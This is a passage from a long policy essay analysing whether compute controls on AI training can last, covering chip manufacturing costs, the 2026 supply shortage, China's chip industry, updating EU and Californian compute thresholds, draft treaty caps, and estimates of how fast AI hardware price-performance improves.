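Deliberate delay is an even bigger problem for this view. A treaty that caps the size or capability of models creates a performance ceiling. The leaders stop there while the price of reaching and exceeding it keeps falling, as in the 20-year cost projections. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that a long pause would gradually let more developers build the dangerous models it was meant to prevent. They think stopping them might take global coordination and strict oversight of compute, and that even this might not give full control. The largest companies could still run more copies of the permitted models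 for defence, but they would no longer have better models than everyone else.

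## The view that slowing chip progress will keep computation scarce

A cap on AI training would last much longer if computation stopped getting cheaper, and the chip industry may be moving toward that point even without regulation. For about five decades, manufacturers made computation cheaper largely by shrinking transistors, the switches that make up a chip. Shrinking them further has become slow and very expensive. Fewer companies can afford each new generation of factory, and governments that regulate those companies can decide who gets the best chips. Governments could also deliberately slow the industry, for example by limiting sales of the machines that print chips.

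### What a transistor costs

Factories print chips on silicon discs called wafers. A new manufacturing generation, or node, usually raises the cost of each wafer but fits more transistors on it. The cost per transistor falls only if density rises faster than the cost of the wafer.

In *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, Bajarin (2026) estimates that transistors are now getting more expensive to make. He thinks their cost had already been almost flat for several generations. In his cost model, a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 to make at TSMC's 5-nanometre node and roughly $11 at its 1.6-nanometre node. (The node names no longer match the size of any part of the chip.) The $11 is the middle of a wide range, and Bajarin is more confident that costs are rising than he is about the exact figure.

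Reports conflict on how much TSMC's wafer prices are rising. HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* gives a price of under $5,000 per wafer ten years ago, about $30,000 at 2 nanometres and possibly $45,000 at 1.6. Sims's *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%* also gives $30,000 at 2 nanometres, which would be 66% more than at 3 nanometres. But TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) puts the increase at only 10–20%. If a 2-nanometre wafer holds about 15% more transistors, roughly what TSMC has announced, the cost per transistor would stay about the same with TrendForce's increase and rise by 44% with Sims's.

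Either way, the effect on the price of an AI chip is small for now. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so at $5.40 per billion its processor costs about $430 to make, while the chip sells for around $30,000. Memory, packaging, research and profit make up the rest. Bajarin puts gross margins on GPUs (the share of the price left after production costs) at around 75%. If competition pushed that margin down to 50%, the price would halve without any technical progress.

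Designers have also sped up chips in ways that don't depend much on smaller transistors. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, while launch prices took about five years to double. Nvidia added circuits specialised for AI arithmetic, and when its processors approached the largest size that the printing equipment could handle, it joined two pieces of silicon together. Del Sozzo and colleagues suspect that the gains from specialisation may be temporary. They also think it implausible that chips can keep getting faster by using narrower numbers; a 16-bit number can be halved only four times before it reaches a single bit.

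Computation could therefore become scarce as this view requires, but only after designers run out of such methods. Limits on energy efficiency might matter sooner.

### The companies that make leading chips

Bajarin estimates that building leading-edge capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at 5 nanometres and costs $28–30 billion at the newest nodes. One reason for the increase is that the newest transistor designs make much of a factory's old equipment obsolete, whereas factories kept 60–70% of it at the last major transition. TSMC dominates leading-edge chipmaking, and Samsung and Intel are its only close competitors.

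All of them depend on ASML for extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light of a very short wavelength to print the finest patterns. ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at around 65 standard EUV machines. It plans to add 30% in 2027 and is looking into another 30% for 2028, which would bring annual capacity to about 110, few enough that an inspector could keep a list of every machine.

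High-bandwidth memory is another bottleneck. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. It is difficult to make because a chip that works on its own can still fail in a stack, and each extra layer adds to the risk. Bajarin writes that buyers have already claimed almost all of the supply into 2028.

Controls on manufacturing can reach chips that data-centre inspections miss. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 60 or so largest AI data centres, including some still under construction, have capacity equal to about 12 million H100s. That is about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. A regulator who inspected all of these sites would still miss most of the world's AI chips, nearly all of which came from a few factories.

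Limiting new EUV machines wouldn't stop chip production. Existing machines would keep running, and ASML sells upgrades that let them process more wafers. The Dutch, Taiwanese, South Korean and American governments would also have to cooperate for decades while giving up large sales. ASML alone expects sales of €44–45 billion in 2026, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

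### The shortage of 2026

Computation is already scarce in the sense that AI companies want more chips than the industry can make. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla finds that demand for tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to process them. Evertiq reports that ASML no longer expects its planned output for 2027 and 2028 to satisfy its customers, some of whom are asking about orders for 2030.

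Consumers are paying for some of this. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a forecast by the market researcher IDC. AI orders and supply agreements take up about half of the available capacity for DRAM (working memory) and NAND (storage). IDC expects the average price of a smartphone to rise 28.7% in 2026 and another 16.5% in 2027. It also expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025.

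Growth in the supply of AI chips has also slowed. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI, the research group that published the estimate, puts growth in 2023 at roughly sixfold. But 2023 was unusual because companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. Even at 2.5-fold a year, quarterly sales would grow almost a hundredfold in five years. Growth shows signs of slowing further since 2024, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

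This is a shortage of factories and machines rather than a technical limit. High prices encourage manufacturers to build more. IDC expects relief in the second half of 2028, though Gangwar mentions industry sources who think it could take until 2029 or 2030. If engineers could no longer make chips that did more work per dollar, extra factories would produce more chips without improving them.

A few years of high prices won't do much to support a control that has to last until the 2040s, and could even weaken it later. Memory makers have often built too much capacity during shortages and then sold cheaply. If demand for AI fell just as the new factories opened, chips and memory would become much easier for everyone to buy.

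### How a slower frontier helps followers

A lasting technical limit would not have that problem, but it would give other manufacturers time to catch up. If each new node doubles the number of transistors that fit in a given area, a company two nodes behind fits only a quarter as many as the leader. If each node adds just 15%, the same company, still two nodes behind, fits about three-quarters as many.

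Know-how also has more time to spread. Engineers change employers, and suppliers sell similar tools to several customers. Patents usually expire after 20 years, so by the late 2040s anyone will be free to use the inventions that companies are patenting today. But patents describe only part of what a manufacturer needs to know, and much of the rest comes from years of running a factory.

Old factories become more valuable, too. If a plant costs $29 billion, processes 50,000 wafers a month, and has to recover the investment in five years, before a better node makes it outdated, the investment adds about $9,700 to the cost of each wafer. If the plant stays competitive for 15 years, that falls to about $3,200. Both figures ignore interest and repairs. Computation could therefore keep getting cheaper for years after transistors stopped shrinking, especially if new competitors also forced down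 margins. Old chips would also keep their value for longer.

A competitor catching up with Nvidia would matter less for controls if both companies used the same manufacturer. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD and Intel have narrowed Nvidia's performance lead, but not enough to threaten its market position. TSMC makes chips for both AMD and Nvidia, so a regulator who controls what leaves TSMC's factories can cover both. A rival that could build its own factories and lithography machines would be a much more serious problem for controls.

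### China's chip industry as a test

China has the strongest reason to become that rival, because export controls prevent its manufacturers from buying EUV machines. Its leading chipmaker, SMIC, instead uses older deep-ultraviolet machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and produces more defective chips. ASML makes about 130 of the advanced deep-ultraviolet machines a year, so a control that covered only EUV would not block this method.

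China is still far behind. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts China's share of the AI compute sold since 2022 at about 10%, including the chips it makes itself, compared with 72% for the United States. One of China's largest AI data centres, which uses Huawei's Ascend chips, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient. The forecast of Huawei's production capacity that Del Sozzo and colleagues cite suggests that the gap will widen.

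Chinese buyers also still seem to want foreign chips badly enough to break the rules. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved about $3 billion worth of them through Malaysia. That is a sign that domestic chips aren't yet an adequate substitute and that some foreign chips get past the controls.

This is good evidence that a rival can spend heavily and still fall behind, at least while the leaders are moving fast and refusing to sell it their best machines, but much weaker evidence about what happens if the leaders slow down. If China's output of AI computing power were a twentieth of the leaders' and grew by 50% a year, its share would shrink while the leaders' output grew 2.5-fold a year. But if the leaders' growth dropped to 20% a year and China's stayed the same, China's output would match theirs in about 13 years. Nobody knows whether China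 could keep up that pace without EUV machines of its own, but a rival has far longer to develop them if transformative AI is decades away.

China's access to advanced chips also depends on what other governments allow companies to export. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that recently proposed changes to American policy could shrink the performance gap between the best chips and those that exporters may sell freely from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold, even without a breakthrough in Chinese manufacturing.

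### People who buy chips and countries that make them

An amateur who wants to train a dangerous model has to buy chips, so slower progress in price-performance would delay them. For a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget and today's algorithms, the wait to match today's leader grows from 18 years to 33 if yearly hardware improvement falls from 30% to 15%. If hardware stopped improving, they could never match it without a bigger budget. A slowdown would therefore help a treaty keep a fixed capability out of private hands, but only if algorithmic progress slowed too. Sixfold yearly gains from algorithms would close a hundredfold gap in under three years even if chips never improved again.

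A country that can build its own chip industry doesn't have to wait for the leaders to lower their prices, and the longer the leaders go without improving, the easier their best chips are to match. Export controls meant to keep such a country behind would probably weaken during a long slowdown, unless governments also kept restricting lithography machines, spare parts and memory. Even those restrictions would only delay a country that was learning to make these things itself. A treaty that included the country would hold up better, because its factories would be inspected like everyone else's.

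The cause of the slowdown also matters. Bajarin argues that AI is the first market large and urgent enough to pay for the newest nodes, and that without it the leading edge would have faced much tighter economic limits. If so, an agreement that postponed advanced AI would also remove much of the money that pays for better chips, and computation would get cheaper more slowly than today's trends suggest. The same would happen if AI proved hard to develop and investors lost interest, though a large stock of chips and factories would remain, and somebody would want to use them.

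A government that deliberately limited chip production would have more control over the timing, but it would also raise prices for people who have nothing to do with AI. Phone prices in 2026 give some idea of how much. Voters might accept higher prices for a few years, particularly after an AI disaster, but a limit meant to last for decades would have to survive many elections and changes of government in several countries.

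## The view that controls can be renewed as hardware improves

A government that can't slow the chip industry can still update its own rules as hardware improves. On this view, a compute control is like a tax bracket, which inflation makes obsolete only if nobody adjusts it. Officials can change a rule's limit, such as the number of operations a training run may use. They can change the measure, for example by counting dollars instead of operations. They can also extend the rule beyond training runs to companies or research.

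Gupta and Reddie (2023), in *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls*, propose updating the thresholds in American chip rules every two years and reviewing what the thresholds measure every five, with a standing committee of technical experts. They want the review because old measures can miss new designs. The 2022 rules were based partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Cerebras makes a chip the size of a whole wafer, which needs to exchange far less data because so much fits on one piece of silicon. According to Gupta and Reddie, it fell below the thresholds even though it could compete with Nvidia's chips at some image-recognition work.

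### Up or down

Whether a threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If a government wants to keep rivals behind the frontier, it can raise the threshold as chips improve, because selling them last generation's hardware doesn't help them catch up with the current generation. It can also raise the threshold if the rule is meant to keep frontier training visible. Each increase exempts someone from the rule, so increases are easy to accept.

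A rule meant to keep a fixed capability scarce needs a compute threshold that falls as algorithms improve, because developers can then reach the capability with fewer operations. Each time the threshold is lowered, the rule covers more people.

The two kinds of rule diverge quickly. In Epoch AI's central projection, the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year until 2030, while Scher and colleagues assume that the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. If both rules started at 10^25 operations, then after five years the frontier rule would stand at about 2 × 10^28 and the capability rule at about 4 × 10^22, roughly 500,000 times lower.

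If nobody changes a threshold, cheaper chips bring more developers over it, while better algorithms let others build stronger models without crossing it.

### The European and Californian thresholds

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that the count includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, as well as the main training run.

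The European Commission can raise or lower the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects. This power lasts five years at a time and renews automatically unless either body opposes the renewal. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it.

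The Act's preamble gives algorithmic improvements as a reason to adjust the threshold, which suggests lowering it. But the Act defines the capabilities it targets by comparison with the most advanced models, which suggests raising the threshold as those models improve. The Commission will have to decide which consideration matters more.

California's 2025 law SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change the thresholds.

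An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have let a new state agency update the threshold on its own. It also covered a model only if the training compute cost more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing in part that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

Under the cost test in SB 1047, the amount of compute needed for a training run to be covered would have risen automatically as hardware improved. If price-performance grows by 30% a year, $100 million buys about 14 times as many operations after ten years, so the law would have continued to cover only very expensive runs. That suits a rule about frontier models, but models with any fixed level of capability would gradually have fallen outside the law.

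Some researchers have proposed the opposite, a threshold that falls automatically as algorithms improve. It would be set in "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for algorithmic progress, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. If the threshold were 10^25 operations as of 2023, a developer with better algorithms than those of 2023 would reach it with fewer actual operations. However, there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute, and estimates of algorithmic progress differ too much for a law to rely on one of them.

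### How many models cross the line

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train, and it can't rule out another 22. The newest models on its list came out in May 2025, so the number today must be higher. Many of the estimates are rough because Epoch AI often inferred training compute from test scores when developers disclosed too little. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

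Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) makes a similar projection for California's threshold of 10^26 operations, but it covers only notable models and doesn't count later versions of the same model separately. The table compares the total number of models above that fixed threshold with the number of new models each year that use more than a tenth of the largest training run's compute.

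| Scenario | Above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | Above 10^26 by 2030 | New models near the largest run, in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment levels off | 10 | 61 | 3 |
| Current trends continue | 30 | 235 | 11 |
| Investment booms and spreads | 80 | 528 | 56 |

If current trends continue, a regulator who kept the threshold at a tenth of the largest run would have about 11 new models to examine in 2030. If the threshold stayed at 10^26, it would cover more than 200 models in total by then. This is good evidence that updating the threshold can keep a frontier rule manageable, at least while compute remains concentrated. Even the 56 models a year in the boom scenario would be a lot of work but not impossible to examine.

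### Frontier models below the line

The table assumes that the models worth examining are the ones that took the most operations to train. Kaplan's disclosure that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations is a serious problem for that assumption, because some of them advanced the frontier. As backslashN points out, the figure includes training after the initial stage, so counting fine-tuning, as California does, wouldn't bring them above the threshold. SB 53 still covers Anthropic if it has trained even one larger model, but the law's requirement to publish a report with each new frontier model wouldn't apply to the smaller ones. The EU threshold is ten times lower and probably still covers them.

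Raising California's threshold to keep up with the largest training runs would therefore exempt models that regulators want to see. Lowering it to 10^25 operations would cover most of those models, but also many others that nobody worries about.

Operation counts also miss improvements made after training, such as better prompting. *The role of compute thresholds* cites estimates that these can be worth as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. Small specialised models with low counts can also be dangerous. When researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-design program, to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, it found tens of thousands in under six hours, including some known chemical agents. A threshold low enough to cover such programs would also cover a huge amount of ordinary science.

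For these reasons, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using an operation count only as a first filter. Models above the threshold would get a closer look, and test results would determine what their developers had to do. Regulators would update the threshold and add other measures as the technology changed. Tests come closer to measuring danger than operation counts do, but they are expensive, nobody has standardised them, and a developer can't know the results before training the model.

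Another possible measure is loss, a model's prediction error. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. An advantage of a limit on loss is that it wouldn't need lowering each time someone found a more efficient way to reach the same loss. But Kaplan, who is open to shared measures, notes that loss describes the model after the first stage of training. It doesn't reflect the later reinforcement learning that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems. If progress comes increasingly from reinforcement learning, a limit on loss would miss it.

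### Treaties with caps that can tighten

Treaties that cap computation depend much more on upkeep, because their thresholds have to fall over time. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early draft that borrows principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes an agency with explicit power to lower the limit on computation "to compensate for better algorithms".

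The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations, requires monitoring of those above 10^22, and bans using more than 10^23 operations to train existing models further. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10^24 limit and published the weights of many. A treaty could no longer stop people from using those, and could only try to stop them from making large improvements.

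The limit on unmonitored chips supports the limit on training runs. With 8-bit numbers and half their peak speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so someone who stayed just inside the chip limit could break the ban only very slowly. To close some loopholes, the draft also limits the total memory of an unmonitored cluster as well as its speed, and it doesn't let developers lower their operation count by switching to numbers with fewer bits.

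These caps are low enough to still work after Kaplan's disclosure, since sixteen H100s would need about 200 years to perform 10^26 operations. A training run of 10^25 operations would be harder to police because about 1,300 H100s could complete it in three months. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips but are unsure about one with 1,000.

The caps would not tighten automatically. The treaty's technical body would test models from monitored training runs to see how much developers can now achieve with a given number of operations. If delay would be dangerous, the body's director-general could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and either could veto the change.

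Scher and colleagues see the need for agreement as protection against pressure to relax the rules, but it also makes the rules hard to tighten. If the two governments disagreed for five years while the operations needed to train a given model fell threefold a year, a training run just under the ban could produce a model that would originally have taken 240 times as many operations. A treaty could avoid this by lowering the cap every year unless both governments agreed to stop. The draft has no such clause, perhaps because nobody can predict the right rate.

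Scher and colleagues would rather prevent most of the progress that makes it necessary to update the caps. Their treaty restricts research on more efficient training, chip manufacturing and better AI chips, partly because efficient chips use less electricity and make data centres easier to hide. If these restrictions worked perfectly, the caps would hardly need to change. Enforcement would take a lot of work, especially for hardware, because Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, while the main hardware companies employ about a million people. They suggest monitoring the hardware companies rather than individual employees.

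### Who does the upkeep

A control can last for decades only if successive governments keep supporting it. President Biden's executive order let the Secretary of Commerce update its thresholds regularly, but this did not stop President Trump from revoking the whole order less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Legislation is harder to undo, but it can be slow to change, and *The role of compute thresholds* warns that outdated definitions of new technologies have become useless or even counterproductive in the past. It suggests letting agencies change a threshold before taking public comments, and giving them a fixed date for each review. American agencies are more likely to carry out reviews when they have a clear interval.

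Lobbying probably makes it easier to raise thresholds than to lower them. When regulators raise a threshold, the companies that are no longer covered are grateful, and few other people notice. When regulators lower one, they create new opponents, first smaller AI companies and universities and eventually people who just own a fast computer. These opponents can point out, often correctly, that they have done nothing dangerous. An agreement to delay superintelligence would have to overcome this opposition repeatedly because it would need to keep lowering its threshold, whereas a rule about the frontier might never need to lower its own.

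Lower limits also apply to hardware that people already own. Scher and colleagues would let owners keep their chips and use them remotely after moving them to a monitored facility, much like renting from a cloud company. This would be a small burden for a business with 100 H100s. They expect the limit might have to fall from 16 to 8, which would still affect few individuals. If the research ban failed, the limit could fall far enough to cover consumer computers. They doubt that governments could monitor those at all and think it would be wrong to try.

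## How fast AI hardware is getting cheaper

After 20 years, the same training run would cost almost 180 times as much if price-performance grew by 15% a year as it would if it grew by 49%. Published estimates cover nearly the whole range between those two rates, mainly because researchers have measured different chips, kinds of arithmetic and periods.

### The latest measurements

The 49% figure comes from Epoch AI, which looked at what buyers spent on 24 AI chips from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. It rated each chip by total processing performance (TPP), the American export-control measure that multiplies peak operations per second by bit width. For every quarter it then calculated

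performance per dollar = total TPP of all chips sold ÷ total price of all chips sold,

in 2025 dollars. Popular chips therefore count for more than chips that hardly anyone bought.

Most of the growth came after mid-2024. Until then, performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year, while most of the money was going to H100s and closely related chips. It then grew by roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. With only twelve quarters of data, the estimate of overall growth depends on the method. A line fitted through all the quarters rises by 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36–66%), but comparing the first quarter with the last gives about 40%. The data end before Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, which was already shipping in November 2026 according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

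Del Sozzo and colleagues cover a much longer period, 2007 to 2025, but only one company. They collected data on 102 Nvidia data-centre chips and found that 16-bit speed per dollar grew by 41% a year and 32-bit speed per dollar by 31%. Each chip counts once, however many Nvidia sold. The figures use launch prices, and adjusting these for inflation would raise the 41% to about 44%. Prices are the weakest part of the data because Nvidia usually publishes no official price for its best chips, large customers negotiate their own deals, and the per-dollar figures leave out about a third of the chips.

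### Why older estimates are lower

In 2022, Epoch AI studied 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, including gaming cards. Their 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.5 years, growing about 33% a year. The GPUs that AI researchers used improved somewhat faster, though the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier estimates of the doubling time ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years.

| Study | Chips | Arithmetic | Yearly growth per dollar | Doubling time |
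|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 AI chips, weighted by spending | Any, adjusted for bit width | 49% | 1.7 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre chips | 16-bit | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre chips | 32-bit | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | GPUs used in AI research | 32-bit | 40% | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | All 470 GPUs | 32-bit | 33% | 2.5 years |
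| Epoch AI, 2022 | Best GPU of each month | 32-bit | 26% | 3.0 years |

In a later study, Epoch AI estimated that price-performance grew 30% a year for both 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues give two reasons why their 16-bit figure is higher. Epoch AI had included many devices that few AI developers use. It had also drawn separate trends for a chip's ordinary arithmetic circuits and for its tensor cores, which are circuits specialised in multiplying blocks of numbers. Nvidia introduced tensor cores in 2017, and the switch to them made its chips much faster at AI work. Separate trends don't capture that jump.

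Del Sozzo and colleagues are right to include the jump from tensor cores if the aim is to measure how much cheaper AI training became, since developers switched to them as soon as they could. But that jump can happen only once, so the slower trends may be a better guide to the next 20 years.

All of these studies use peak speeds from manufacturers' specifications. Real training may have gained less, because memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. Other workloads may have gained more, since Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The studies also count only the purchase price of the chip, and leave out electricity, cooling and buildings.

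### Where the gains came from

Nvidia's best chip performed about 4 trillion operations per second in 2012 and 20,000 trillion in 2024. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, breaks down this 5,000-fold gain in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024). The factors in the table multiply to about 4,800, and the last column gives each one's share of the total on a logarithmic scale.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share |
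|---|---|---|
| Narrower numbers, from 32 bits to 4 | 32 | 41% |
| Instructions that do more arithmetic at once | 12.5 | 30% |
| Better manufacturing, mostly smaller transistors | 3 | 13% |
| Skipping multiplications by zero | 2 | 8% |
| Two large pieces of silicon instead of one | 2 | 8% |

These are gains in speed. Speed per dollar grew much more slowly because chips became more expensive, in part because the second piece of silicon adds to the cost. Manufacturing contributed strikingly little, a threefold gain over 12 years, or about 10% a year.

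Dally explains the gain from instructions in a talk for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026). Before a chip can do any arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers it needs. On older GPUs this took about 20 times as much energy as the multiplication and addition that followed. A tensor core does at least 128 operations per instruction, so the overhead for each operation is much smaller. On current chips the overhead is about 11% of the energy that goes into arithmetic. Eliminating it would save only a tenth of the total, so engineers can't repeat the 12.5-fold gain this way.

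Skipping zeros has a limit too. Nvidia's chips can double their speed if at least two of every four numbers are zero, but a developer has to arrange the model to fit that pattern. Dally still thinks there is more to gain from skipping zeros.

### From 32 bits to 4

Narrower numbers helped so much because a chip multiplies much as people do on paper, combining every digit of one number with every digit of the other. Halving the width of both numbers therefore cuts the work to about a quarter. Nvidia's engineers went from 32 bits to 16, then 8, then 4, as AI developers learned to make do with less precise arithmetic.

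A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Narrowing numbers eightfold again would require numbers half a bit wide, which is impossible. Engineers could try 2-bit or even 1-bit numbers, but Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* says there is "little or no room to shrink further". Engineers could also make better use of the same number of bits. According to Dally, careful scaling already makes Nvidia's 4-bit format about as accurate as an ordinary 6-bit one, and numbers stored as logarithms would be easier to multiply. He doesn't suggest that such refinements could provide another 32-fold gain.

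A measure that ignores bit width can make past progress look much faster than it was. One version of "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang, shows about a thousandfold gain in eight years. It compares the P100 of 2016, at 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with the B200 of 2024, at 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. TPP multiplies operations per second by bit width and excludes the speedup from skipping zeros, which accounts for half of the B200's figure. On this measure, the P100 scores about 300 and the B200 about 40,000, a gain of roughly 130-fold.

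The correction works well when halving the bit width doubles a chip's speed, as it usually does. It works less well for Nvidia's B300, which is about 3.1 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones. The chip's TPP is 56,000 calculated from its 4-bit speed and 36,000 from its 8-bit speed, and the American rules use the higher figure. Some of the recent growth in TPP per dollar may therefore come from lower-precision arithmetic, and a developer whose training run needs 8-bit arithmetic wouldn't get the full benefit.

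### What chips cost and what buyers pay

Nvidia could cut its prices a lot and still make a profit. A Blackwell B200 costs about $6,400 to make and sells for $30,000–40,000, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. About $2,900 of the cost is for high-bandwidth memory, and $900 is for the silicon that does the arithmetic. The selling price implies a gross margin of around 80% on the chip itself, before research and development. Across all its products, including complete servers, Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter ending in October 2026. The company expects 71–72% in the following quarter, secwatch.observer reports.

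Google and Amazon avoid much of that margin by designing their own chips and paying other companies to make them. At the prices they pay, Amazon's Trainium2 gives 4.4 times as much TPP per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price, and Google's TPU v6e gives 5.9 times as much. Nvidia's GB300, a newer chip than either, gives only 2.3 times as much at its selling price. Epoch AI warns that this comparison favors Google and Amazon, because an outside buyer would probably have to pay more for their chips. At an 80% margin, Nvidia's selling price is five times its cost, so a Blackwell chip that gives 1.8 times an H100's performance per dollar at full price would give about nine times at manufacturing cost.

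Competition could bring some of this saving to other buyers. Google and Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, have begun selling them to outside customers. Broadcom's shipments in the third quarter of 2026 had as much computing power as 2 million H100s, twice the previous quarter's total, according to Epoch AI. But Nvidia's margins have stayed high so far, and they may not fall much while AI companies want more chips than the industry can make.

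If Nvidia's margin on a chip fell from 80% to 50%, the price cut would improve price-performance as much as a little over two years of growth at 49% a year, or three and a half years at 30%. Selling at manufacturing cost would match four to six years of growth, but Nvidia couldn't do that for long because it also has to pay for research. A price cut of this kind could happen only once, so it would matter little over 30 years, but it could undermine a control earlier than its designers expected.

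Lower margins would also help some buyers more than others. Google and Amazon already get many of their chips at close to cost, so they would gain less than a university or a small company that buys from Nvidia. Cheaper computation normally helps leaders and followers alike, but lower margins would help followers catch up with any leader that makes its own chips.

### How far the trend can be projected

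Three years of data, with only one change of chip generation, are a poor basis for forecasting several decades. Even if the true rate lies within Epoch AI's confidence interval, price-performance could grow anywhere from about 470-fold to 25,000-fold in 20 years. The interval reflects only how closely twelve quarters of data fit a line, so it doesn't allow for a change in the trend.

The longer record gives more reason to expect computation to keep getting cheaper. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the price-performance of ordinary computer processors has grown tenfold every 7.7 years since 1940, or about 35% a year. That trend continued through the replacement of vacuum tubes by transistors and of single transistors by integrated circuits. When chipmakers could no longer raise clock speeds much, they put more processing cores on each chip. People have often identified an obstacle they expected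 to end progress, and engineers have so far found a way around it.

However, price-performance has sometimes grown more slowly than its long-run average. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra estimated that it took three to four years to double between about 2008 and 2018, or growth of 19–26% a year. We also can't tell from the record where the next gains will come from. Narrower numbers and better instructions provided about 70% of Nvidia's progress since 2012 on a logarithmic scale, and neither can provide nearly as much again. In his 2024 slides, Dally expected a further tenfold improvement in efficiency from better handling of zeros, better number formats and less movement of data. He gave no date and didn't call it a limit. If all of that improvement turned into lower prices, it would be enough for price-performance to grow 30% a year for about nine years.

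Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* estimates when GPUs will stop getting faster. Its model is fitted to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and uses only transistor size and the number of cores. It assumes that transistors can't shrink below about 0.7 nanometres and that each core needs a minimum number of them. The median dates for reaching these limits are 2030 for transistor size and 2033 for cores, and the model predicts that GPU speeds will stop rising sometime between 2027 and 2035. An industry roadmap cited in the paper similarly projects that transistor size will level off around 2028.

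These dates are much less alarming for the chip industry than they sound. The model leaves out tensor cores, chips stacked in layers and, because it measures 32-bit speed, lower-precision number formats. These omissions include most of what made AI chips faster over the past decade. The model also forecasts speed rather than price, and prices could keep falling for years after speed levels off.

In her 2020 forecast, Cotra expected the price of computation to level off after falling about a millionfold from its 2020 level, taking into account smaller transistors, specialised designs and economic efficiencies. If price-performance doubled every 2.5 years, as she assumed for the mid-2020s, this would take 50 years. If she is right, prices will level off too late to help a control that has to last until 2045.

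For planning over 20 years, a range of 15–35% a year seems more defensible than 49%. The top of the range is the average since 1940. The bottom is somewhat above the 10% a year that Nvidia got from manufacturing alone, to allow for some progress in design. At these rates, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost between about $250,000 and $6 million in 20 years, even without better algorithms. A rate below 15% is possible if rising wafer prices cancel out the gains from manufacturing and designers run out of ideas. A rate of 49% is also possible, but designers would have to keep finding improvements as large as tensor cores and 4-bit arithmetic.

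## Physical limits on the energy efficiency of chips

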